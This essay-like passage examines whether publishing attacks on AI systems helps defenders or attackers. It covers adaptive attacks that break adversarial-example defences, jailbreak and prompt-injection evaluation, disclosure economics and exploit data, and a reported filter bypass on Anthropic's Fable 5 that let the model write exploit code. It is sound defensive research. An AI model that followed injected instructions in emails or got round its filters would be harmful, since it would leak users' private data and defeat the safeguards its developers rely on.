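Checking whether a system is exposed to an attack is the hardest task to handle privately. A trusted laboratory could run the attack on any system whose owner asks and report only whether it succeeded, but the owner could record the attack when the system receives it. Anyone could obtain the attack this way by setting up an open-weight model and claiming to be its owner, so the laboratory would have to decide which applicants to believe.

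## Why one fixed attack is not enough to test a defence

If an attack stops working after a defender changes her system, she may conclude that she has removed the flaw when she has only blocked that one attack. Publishing a reference implementation makes this mistake more likely, because anyone who builds a defence can keep adjusting it until the published attack fails. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have spent years breaking each other's defences.

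### How a defence can hide a flaw

A standard attack on an image classifier calculates how the model's score for the correct answer would change if each pixel were slightly lighter or darker. It then alters the image in the direction that lowers the score, which researchers call the gradient, and repeats. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the attack alters the image in unhelpful directions or stops, even when an image very similar to the original would fool the model.

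A simple example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A model reduces each picture to a single reading and reports a stop sign if the reading is 50 or more. The attacker can change the reading by up to 8. The model is tested on 100 pictures of stop signs, with readings spread evenly between 50 and 70. The attacker can push the roughly 40 pictures with readings below 58 under 50, so the model's robust accuracy is about 60 percent. The standard attack finds all 40, because each small reduction in the reading slightly lowers the model's score for "stop sign", and the attack keeps going in that direction.

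The developer then adds a defence that rounds every reading down to a multiple of ten, so that 53 becomes 50. If the attack lowers 53 to 52.9, the rounded reading is still 50 and the score doesn't change. The attack therefore gets no information about which way to change the reading. It fails on almost every picture, and the developer reports a robust accuracy of nearly 100 percent. But lowering the reading to 49 makes it round down to 40, so the same 40 pictures are as vulnerable as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it while working out which way to change the readings, then test the altered picture on the real model. Robust accuracy falls back to 60 percent. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack.

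Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described several ways that real defences hide the gradient. Some use operations like the rounding above. Others change each image at random before classifying it, so the attack gets a different direction every time, and an adaptive attacker has to average over many random changes. Designers often hide the gradient without meaning to, and may believe that their model has become more robust.

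### The re-examinations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine supposedly withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the seven was a method of detecting altered images that its inventors said they had not meant as a defence. The two remaining defences used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

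One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, divides each colour value into steps, much like the rounding in the toy model. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 50 percent on CIFAR-10, and 80 percent when they added adversarial training. The adaptive attack reduced these figures to zero and 30 percent. Adversarial training alone gives about 50 percent, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The designers had trained the model against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack. A weak reference attack can therefore damage a defence as well as mislead the people testing it.

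Another defence used random changes, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack on them as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers of defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and still got past all of them. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0 percent to 0.16 percent. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they didn't drop any defence after seeing how it performed.

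Many of the designers had reused an adaptive attack that somebody else had built to defeat an earlier defence. Without adapting it to their own defence, they were testing against a fixed attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers encouraged this by describing only the attack that finally worked, and not how its inventors had found it or what else they had tried.

One of the thirteen defences was tuned to known attacks in a different way. Those attacks tended to produce images that either made the model abnormally confident or lay very close to the boundary between two answers. The defence checked for signs of both, and its reported detection rate was 71.4 percent of altered images. Tramèr and colleagues made altered images that resembled ordinary ones in both respects, and the defence detected none of them. It detected the products of particular attacks without making the classifier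 itself any harder to fool.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training continues to hold up in tests, but it works poorly for very large models.

### A defence that passed the standard test

A more recent case shows how much a fixed attack can miss. "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that copies each image at several resolutions, adds random noise and combines the answers from different layers of the model. It did well when its designers tested it with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model from the designers' code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images. In the table, each attack from the third row on adds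 to the one before.

| Attack | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Ordinary attack with 500 small steps | 54.0% |
| Prepared on a copy without the part that hides the gradient | 32.6% |
| Averaged over the model's random choices | 27.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% |

For each image, Zhang and colleagues also took the better result from this attack and a second adaptive one, which lowered the figure to 10.9 percent. They used only techniques that were already known. About 62 of the 100 images had seemed safe under AutoAttack, but at least 51 of those were vulnerable. The sample is small, but sampling error couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 51 points.

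The designers were partly to blame for how they used the test, since their model makes random choices and the RobustBench leaderboard excludes such models. But someone who reads only that a defence "withstands AutoAttack" can't know that the test was a bad fit.

### Why language models are harder to test

Language model defences have the same problem as those for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

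Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such overestimates are harder to avoid with language models because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, revises one they released in 2025.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model gives the wrong label and the image has changed by no more than a fixed amount. For language models, nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer, and a jailbreak can be any text of any length. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Even an apparent success may be meaningless, such as when a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it.

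Strong attacks are also harder to find for language models than for image models. With image models, automatic search finds stronger attacks than people can, and a developer can run it throughout training. With language models, human experts still find stronger attacks than programs do, Rando and colleagues report. Developers therefore tend to train on the attacks they already know, which makes it easy to tune a model to resist those attacks without removing the underlying flaw.

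Researchers then usually have another language model judge whether an attack worked. Some judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. If a developer's filter resembles the judge, the defence can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter blocks the answers the judge would flag and the judge misses the harmful answers the filter lets through. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe, but it is useless. Companies often update the models on their servers without announcing it, so researchers cannot repeat earlier tests.

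The success of a prompt injection is easier to judge. If a hidden instruction tells an email assistant to forward private correspondence, a tester can check whether the message went out. A reference implementation can therefore define success exactly, but an attacker can still word the instruction in endless ways.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but argue that this shows progress against average attacks and very little against the worst ones. Their title makes a stronger claim than this argument supports. Making jailbreaks rarer is real progress if a successful one only produces an insult, but the worst case matters much more if a single success could help someone build a weapon.

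### New kinds of flaw and new variants

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando (2025) argues against most work that publishes more attacks. He compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for the best score on the same collection of photographs, and he wants researchers to look for new kinds of flaw instead. Developers learned something when someone first showed that a fictional setting could get a model past its safeguards, but they learn very little from another fictional setting that succeeds 5 percent more often. He grants that small contributions can bring people into the field and build up knowledge, but he thinks researchers' time would usually be better spent on something else.

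Each published variant of a known attack helps defenders less than the one before. The first publication alerts every developer to a weakness they may not have known about. The next few variants help them check that a fix covers more than one wording. If a developer still hasn't acted after twenty, the reason is probably not a lack of examples. The variants' value to attackers may fall more slowly, because a new wording can get past a filter trained on the old ones. Publishing the twentieth variant may therefore be wrong even if it was right to publish the first attack.

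Testers need variants of an attack to catch a defence tuned to just one version. But the variants work best for this while they are secret, because a developer can't tune a defence to inputs she has never seen. Someone with twenty variants could publish the general weakness with an example or two, give the developer several more, and leave the rest with an independent tester. Outsiders would then have to trust that the hidden test was fair.

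A variant of an attack also matters more when a company has announced that it fixed the flaw. Researchers may not be surprised that a slightly different wording still works, but customers who believed the announcement need to know. The finder can tell them that the fix failed and leave the new wording unpublished.

### What a fixed attack can still show

A fixed attack is still useful. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of security, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Running a fixed attack is therefore an easy way to reject bad defences, and AutoAttack has exposed many.

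Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers propose 100 defences, of which 10 are sound. A standard attack defeats 60 of the 90 weak ones. Of the 40 that pass, one in four is sound, compared with one in ten before the test. Once designers tune their defences to the attack, it may defeat only 20 of the 90. Then 80 pass and only one in eight of them is sound, so passing means little, though failing still shows that a defence is weak. A defence tuned to a published attack may also stop people who just copy that attack, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

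Rando and colleagues see a similar role for small, exactly defined problems, such as jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a fixed amount of text. Failing such a test would clearly show that a model is unsafe, though passing wouldn't show that it is safe. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame much of the past decade's wasted effort on researchers who chased good scores without rigorous, standardised tests. Their call for better shared tests is an argument for improving reference implementations.

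Rejecting a defence is fair only if the attack stayed within the limits of the test. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues made the defence look weaker than it was, because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug in the attack code, which he could hardly have done from a published success rate.

### What a better reference implementation would contain

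These failures suggest what should go into a reference implementation besides the attack itself and a record of the model version, the settings and what counted as success:

- Exact limits on what the attacker may know and how far he may alter the input, and preferably a target model that people can download and keep.
- Code that testers can adapt to a new defence, with an account of how its makers developed it and which attempts failed. A list of finished inputs is much easier to tune a defence to.
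- A practice target with a known flaw, on which the attack ought to succeed every time. When Zhang and colleagues built one, the original evaluation's attack passed only 60 percent of the time, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.
- A separate program that takes the altered inputs and checks them against the original model and the agreed limits. Zhang and colleagues added one after their bug.
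- Checks for signs of a hidden gradient. An attack on an image classifier should always succeed if it may change the image without limit, and an attacker with full access to the model shouldn't do worse than one with less.

Testers also need access to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues could study all thirteen defences because the designers had published their code or supplied it on request. Nasr and colleagues urge designers to release their code and make it easy for people to try to break the defence.

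A reference implementation of this kind would also help attackers more than a single working input would. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their attack, but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous, because people would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the defences' designers before publishing and offered them code or examples. All but one of the teams replied and accepted that the attacks worked. The attacks targeted research models, so releasing the code afterwards put few people at risk. With a live product, the notes on adapting the attack may be the most dangerous part to publish, because they can still help an attacker after the company has blocked the original input.

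## What attackers gain from published code

Attackers can download a reference implementation as easily as defenders can, but Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" suggests that some attackers gain more from it than others. A capable group, such as an intelligence agency, may already have the attack. Someone with some skill gains most from the idea, while someone with little skill gains most from working code.

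Publication can even cost a capable group money. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) puts the market value of a new software flaw at between $5,000 and $500,000. Buyers sometimes paid in instalments and made each later payment only if the flaw was still unpatched.

### What an attack costs

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, treated the decision to attack as a matter of profit. An attacker spends F to write or obtain working code and then c on each attempt, and he can make up to k attempts. Each success is worth v to him. A share n of all computers has the flaw, and a share p of those already has the patch. In slightly simplified notation, he attacks if

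F < k · [v · n · (1 − p) − c].

Publishing a description lets more attackers learn that the flaw exists and makes the code easier to write. Publishing the code brings F close to zero. A patch raises p only as fast as people install it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth $10, each attempt costs $1, half of all computers have the flaw, and an attacker can make 1,000 attempts. Before anyone has patched, attacking is profitable if the code costs less than $4,000. A programmer who would need $20,000 worth of work to find the flaw and write the attack will do it only if a published description cuts that to $3,000. A novice who would have to pay someone $10,000 to turn the description into code waits for free code. Once 60 percent of the vulnerable computers have the patch, the most an attacker can spend on code and still break even falls to $1,000, so writing the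 attack from a description is no longer profitable, but running free code is. At 80 percent, attempts only break even, so even free code brings no profit.

These sums apply to criminals who attack computers at random. A spy who wants a particular ministry's files will pay far more for code and won't care how many others have patched.

### Counting attacks before and after disclosure

In a study first published in 2012, Bilge and Dumitras used records from about 11 million computers running Symantec's security products and concentrated on flaws in Windows and Windows software. They started from flaws that were already public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched old download records for the first appearance of each file. If a file first appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, they counted a zero-day attack, meaning an attack on an undisclosed flaw.

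Researchers found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before the flaws were disclosed. Nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. Most of the attacks were narrow, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied.

Bilge and Dumitras reported that the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. This much-quoted figure counts different malicious files, not attacks or victims. Between 183 and 85,000 more variants appeared each day, depending on the flaw. Criminals often repackage one program to look new, which inflates the count, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this explained the whole increase and thought other malware makers had copied attacks that already worked. Their method missed about eight known zero-day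 flaws a year, including many used in attacks through websites, and it couldn't detect attacks on flaws that were still secret.

Arora and colleagues tried to measure the effect of disclosure with honeypots, computers set up as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so nearly everything that reaches one is suspicious. They watched 14 honeypots for nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003 and looked for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Attackers used only 44 of these flaws.

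Their simplest comparison suggests that publishing a flaw without a patch adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day. That figure appears to be a mistake. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the results table lists the drop as a rise. Recalculating from the averages in the same table gives about 0.27. This lower figure still depends on a very uncertain figure for secret flaws in the first period, and the effect disappears if that period is excluded.

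A second calculation, which compares each flaw with itself over time, gives 0.11 more attacks a day after publication and another 0.17 after a patch. A third also accounts for the time since publication and patching. In it, patching a public flaw reduces attacks, while patching a secret one sets off a burst of them. The data therefore don't establish the size of the effect or, in some cases, its direction. Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if a patch was released at the same time, and 40 days if there was no patch. They concluded that patches help attackers write code. Honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, so the study provides little evidence about capable groups.

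Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) had much more data. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that finders had disclosed fully with flaws they had first reported privately. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. The effect was larger when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers prefer periods when defenders are busy. In an earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra found slightly fewer attacks in total after immediate disclosure.

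In the LSE Business Review, the two researchers declined to conclude that private reporting is better. Attackers give up when an attack stops working, so the fact that attacks end earlier after full disclosure suggests that it also makes defenders act sooner. But an attack in the first week is more likely to reach an unpatched computer than one in the tenth, so the same number of attacks could do more damage if they come early.

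### Attack code and attacks

These three studies measured disclosure, with or without code. Some newer data separate the two. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied what happened after Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview. The firms disclosed many more flaws, and the number with public attack code rose roughly in proportion, by about two thirds compared with other large firms outside China. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

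Mosk attributes this to attackers' limited capacity, which leads them to choose the flaws they expect to gain most from. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate rise. Most of the additional flaws were ones that attackers hadn't been using. The result is good evidence that most published code never leads to an attack, but weaker evidence about the effect of publishing code for a flaw that attackers badly want.

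Attackers exploit many of the flaws they want before those flaws are published. These firms disclosed flaws between January 2024 and March 2026, and attackers had exploited some of them by late October 2026. Of the exploited flaws, 57 percent were already under attack when they became public. Those early attackers didn't need published code, although publication may have brought in others.

Errors in exploitation records can make published attack code look more dangerous than it is. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to date the first exploitation of each of 3,758 flaws. In their first measurement, 40 percent of the dates were actually the dates when someone published attack code, because one data collector had recorded publication as exploitation. In data like that, attacks seem to follow publication instantly because both dates record the same event.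 Even after the correction, most of the dates were only the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the attacks began.

### Why more attacks may not mean more harm

A count of attacks doesn't show how many succeeded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a few skilled attackers make 100 attempts on a secret flaw and 90 succeed. Security products don't recognise the attack yet, so they record none of these attempts. The flaw then becomes public along with a patch, and in the following months attackers make 1,500 attempts, of which 4 percent succeed. Recorded attacks rise from zero to 1,500, but successful attacks fall from 90 to 60.

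If people install the patch slowly and 30 percent of the later attempts succeed, there are 450 successful attacks instead, and disclosure has done serious harm. The number of attempted attacks is the same in both cases, so a researcher would also need to know how many vulnerable computers remained and what the attackers did once they got in. None of the three older studies measured that. The harm also depends on the victim, since a secret attack on one defence ministry may matter more than thousands of break-ins on home computers.

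### React2Shell and Copy Fail

The React2Shell attacks on more than 50 organisations are a clearer case of published code causing harm. McKee writes in SC Media that attackers breached these networks before the owners could patch or prepare. If he is right that well-resourced groups would have written their own code, some of the victims might have been attacked anyway. He doesn't estimate how many, and having to write the code would at least have delayed those groups.

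Until recently, defenders were also much slower to produce the detection rules that McKee counts on. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined a set of flaws as they stood in September 2025. For 33 of them, Python attack code had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a rule for detecting the attack in computer logs.

The Linux flaw Copy Fail shows how much can depend on who has received a fix. Most people get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to add the central developers' fixes to its own version. According to Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit*, the security firm Theori told the central developers about the flaw on 23 March 2026, and they fixed it on 1 April. Theori didn't use the mailing list normally used to warn distributors.

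On 29 April it published the details with a 732-byte script that gives anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine complete control of that machine. The script worked on several major distributions with an estimated success rate of 100 percent. Maruccia reports in *"Copy Fail" is a rare Linux bug* that the large distributors had no widespread fixes ready at the time, and that working attacks were on the code-sharing site GitHub within 24 hours. Within days, according to The Decoder, Iranian attackers were using the flaw to take over servers and flood other sites with traffic.

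Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* says that Theori published the script so that defenders could check their own systems and test vendors' patches, which is the usual reason for publishing attack code. But administrators who ran it on the first day would have learned that they were vulnerable before they could install a fix. They could have switched off the affected component in the meantime, but a written warning would have been enough for that. The distributors did need a way to test their patches, but Theori could have sent them the script privately.

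The fix had been public for four weeks when Theori published, so a skilled attacker could already have worked out the flaw from it. Yet the reported attacks came only after Theori published. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, but more likely, hardly anybody had realised what this fix was for among all the changes that Linux developers make. Attackers could use the description to identify the fix and the script to attack without studying it. Because the two came out together, it's impossible to know how much each contributed.

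In October 2026, Mascellino's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* reported on six more Linux flaws. One of them became public with a working attack before developers had merged a fix.

### When a patch gives the attack away

Withholding code protects people only while attackers find it hard to write their own. The security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to help him write an attack on React, a tool for building websites, after its makers released several security patches. He started by comparing the new code with the old. The Decoder reports that he had a working attack in 30 minutes, and that this used to take experienced specialists days. Anand has more than ten years' experience and belongs to a successful hacking team, so a novice with the same model would probably have taken longer or failed.

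Attackers often have time to build an attack from an open-source project's fix before the flaw is made public. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which presents a system for generating attacks from patches, examined 26,803 flaws whose fixes were on GitHub. For 97.1 percent of them, the fix became public before the flaw did, a median of 18 days earlier. Until recently, an attacker had to read thousands of ordinary changes to find the few that fixed flaws, but a language model can read them all. Attackers are already automating some of this work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google found an exposed server in November 2026 with an attacker's system for researching flaws and turning them into attacks.

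Models often fail, however. Mosk cites a test on 898 real flaws in which Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Newer models will probably do better. But the public versions of leading models restrict dangerous security work, and the best Chinese model in another test got less than half Mythos Preview's score. A novice who can't program may therefore still depend on someone else's code.

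An attacker who needs someone else's code may not have to wait long for it. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* looked at serious flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and for which public code exists. The code appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. A finder who withholds her code can therefore expect to delay such attackers by days or weeks, unless the flaw is so obscure that nobody else would write code for it. Even a short delay can be valuable, because it comes when the fewest people have installed the patch.

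People can rebuild attacks from patches, and Fang and colleagues rebuilt jailbreaks from papers. This weakens the arguments for both withholding and publishing attack code, because withholding it protects fewer people and defenders need it less. Ready-made code then mainly saves time and effort, especially for those least able to write it themselves, such as a teenage vandal or a small company with no security staff. The vandal can use the code at once, while the company may need it only to confirm that it should install a patch it ought to install anyway.

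### Published attacks on AI systems

All these measurements concern ordinary software. There is little firm evidence from 2025 and 2026 that anyone took an attack on an AI system from an academic paper and used it in a real incident. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude, for example, could have learned how to get around its safeguards from a paper, from a forum or by trial and error.

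The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think publishing is safe. An attack on ordinary software often leaves traces that investigators can match to a particular flaw, and public catalogues collect their reports. A jailbreak may leave no trace outside the developer's records, and a published prompt is hard to connect with its source paper once an attacker has reworded it. A developer also has little reason to announce that a published attack worked on its product.

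Lohn and Hoffman had good reasons in 2022 to call such attacks more useful as warnings than as threats. Researchers often assumed that attackers had the access they needed, and many attacks had to keep working for a long time in changing conditions. For example, suppose the pattern painted on the missile launcher in their example works on 99 percent of video frames. If each frame is independent, the launcher has only a 37 percent chance of staying hidden for 100 frames.

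These obstacles matter much less for AI agents, which are models that can read outside material and act on it with tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker needs no special access to an assistant that reads mail from strangers, and he needs to succeed only once per victim. An email that works on one assistant in 100 would seem weak in a laboratory, but if he sends it to 10,000 assistants, it takes over about 100. He can also gain more than the wrong label he would get from fooling an image classifier, because a hijacked agent may hand over private letters or spend its owner's money. An attack as brittle as the ones Lohn and Hoffman described can therefore now do real damage, whether or not anyone has yet copied one from a paper.

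Novices can use a published attack at once if it is a prompt in plain language. They gain much less from the many academic attacks that are programs, because to run these they may need their own copy of a model and expensive computers. A published jailbreak also saves them little effort if they could find one themselves by trying a few wordings. Publication helps them most when it shows a new kind of attack they wouldn't have thought of and includes an example that works on a product people use.

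Defenders face a similar delay when authors keep their code private. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36 percent of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on language technology security came without usable code, and warns that attackers may benefit while defenders rebuild the attack. But attackers have to rebuild it too, so withholding the code hurts defenders only if attackers are faster or can get the code another way.

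Developers that run models on their own servers could supply some of the missing evidence. They can often search their records for a published attack's wording and count how often it appears before and after the paper comes out, much as Bilge and Dumitras traced malicious files. They could also record whether each attempt succeeded, which the software studies couldn't do. The count would miss prompts that attackers had reworded and attacks on open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

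## Whether the flaw can be fixed once it is known

Attackers can use a published flaw only until defenders fix it, so disclosure helps most where fixes are quick and complete. Fixes for ordinary software often come close to this, because most of its flaws are programming mistakes that a programmer can usually correct by changing a small part of the code. The vendor can then easily distribute one patch that protects everyone who installs it from that flaw.

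Lohn and Hoffman mention two exceptions, the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown, whose fixes took a long time and made computers slower. In a 2022 CSET brief, they predicted that flaws in machine learning would often be like this, and they listed four ways in which machine learning flaws differ from software flaws.

### CSET's four differences

Fixes for AI flaws tend to be partial and expensive. A model's behaviour comes from its training, so removing a weakness may require retraining the model, which can make it worse at other things. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers resist altered images. The winning entry trained on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman also report that OpenAI left a known bug in its GPT-3 language model because retraining would have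 cost an estimated $4.6 million.

This is still true of models themselves, but less true of the products built on them. Developers now add filters, smaller models that check requests and answers. A company can retrain a filter without changing the main model, so a fix no longer has to cost millions, though it is usually still partial.

Lohn and Hoffman's next point, that many AI systems stay vulnerable after their developers learn of a flaw, has held up best. A fix may not exist, may cost too much, or may create another vulnerability. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a photograph may help them make one appear where there is none. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspected no developer could currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

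Some people treat the difficulty of fixing a flaw as a reason to keep it secret. Lohn and Hoffman note that the British government doesn't disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw in such software doesn't make it more secure. They warn that the same reasoning would leave users of many AI systems unaware of the risks. Users can often protect themselves without a patch. For example, someone who learns that a photograph can unlock her phone can switch off face recognition or keep sensitive data elsewhere.

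The other two differences matter less than they did in 2022. Flaws particular to one user's version of a model are less of a concern because millions of people now use the same chatbot, so one fix can protect them all. Brittle attack code is also less of an obstacle, since an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again with little effort.

Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility for security to shift from vendors to users, and with open-weight models it largely has. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, only the developer can change the model or its filters, and a worried customer can do little except stop using it.

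### A model on its developer's servers

Suppose the email assistant from the earlier example, which a stranger's message can trick into forwarding private emails, runs on the company's own servers. After the researcher reports the flaw, engineers collect her attack email, many variations on it, and many harmless emails that look similar. They train a filter to tell the attacks from the harmless emails, then test how many attacks it misses and how many harmless emails it blocks. Once they install the filter on the servers, it protects every customer, and nobody can keep running the old version.

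A company can add a filter very quickly, but making a good one takes longer. If the danger is urgent, the company can start with a crude filter that blocks anything doubtful and improve it later. Anthropic did this with biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The filter caught almost every question about biology and passed it to a less capable model.

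Anthropic spent several weeks on the repair, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It rewrote the rules for what the filter should catch, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the filter. In the company's own tests, the new version diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests. A company can therefore make a central fix within days if it accepts many false alarms, but probably not if it wants few.

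### Copies that nobody can recall

Now suppose the same assistant uses an open-weight model that thousands of businesses have downloaded. The developer can train and publish a better version, but each business then has to hear about the new version, download it, repeat any changes made for its own use, and test the result, which some will never do.

These businesses at least want the fix, since the attack harms their own customers. They can also add a filter without waiting for a new model. With a jailbreak, the person running the copy may be the attacker. He has no reason to install a safer version, and if the model came with a separate filter, he can switch it off. A new version protects people from him only if it is so much more useful that he gives up the old one.

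The newsletter article *Investor and Informant* points out that no government order can withdraw an open-weight model released under a permissive licence. Someone who reports a jailbreak in such a model may help improve later models, but she can't expect the report to make existing copies safe. The report is more useful to people who run those copies honestly, if she can reach them.

### Instructions and data in the same text

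Some flaws are hard to fix wherever the model runs, because they follow from how language models work. A model asked to summarise an email receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the email as one sequence of text. Developers mark which part is which, but the model has learned to treat the parts differently only from examples, so it sometimes follows an instruction in the email as if the user had given it.

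Databases used to have a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into boxes meant for names or addresses, and the database carried them out. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation inside a language model. The model has to process an email's content to summarise it, and anything it processes can affect what it does next.

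The company with the email assistant could try three fixes, each of which covers only part of the problem:

- **Filtering out emails like the researcher's.** This stops her wording and probably many similar ones, but a thief can write the instruction in another way or another language.
- **Training the model to ignore instructions in emails.** This covers more wordings, but users sometimes want the assistant to act on an email, as when a colleague asks for a file. The model still has to guess which instructions the user would approve of.
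- **Asking the user before sending anything to a new address.** The model can still be fooled, but the thief gets no letters unless the user agrees. He may still be able to make the assistant write a false summary, and users who see the question twenty times a day may stop reading it.

The last fix limits the damage without removing the flaw, which is the kind of protection Lohn and Hoffman want disclosure to encourage. A company can add the confirmation step without seeing the exact wording of an attack, as long as it knows that models follow instructions in emails. A general warning may therefore be more useful here than for a software flaw that needs a precise correction.

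Filters against misuse have a related weakness, because many security tasks look the same whether a defender or a criminal is doing them. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference is often who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a filter usually can't tell that from the request. However strict the company makes the filter, it will let through some harmful requests or block some honest ones.

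### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement over one such filter led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models worldwide. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including a filter set to block even many requests that were probably harmless. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

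Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the filter. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

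The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

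Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to cut off access to a commercial AI model already in public use. Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter.

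### How serious was the finding?

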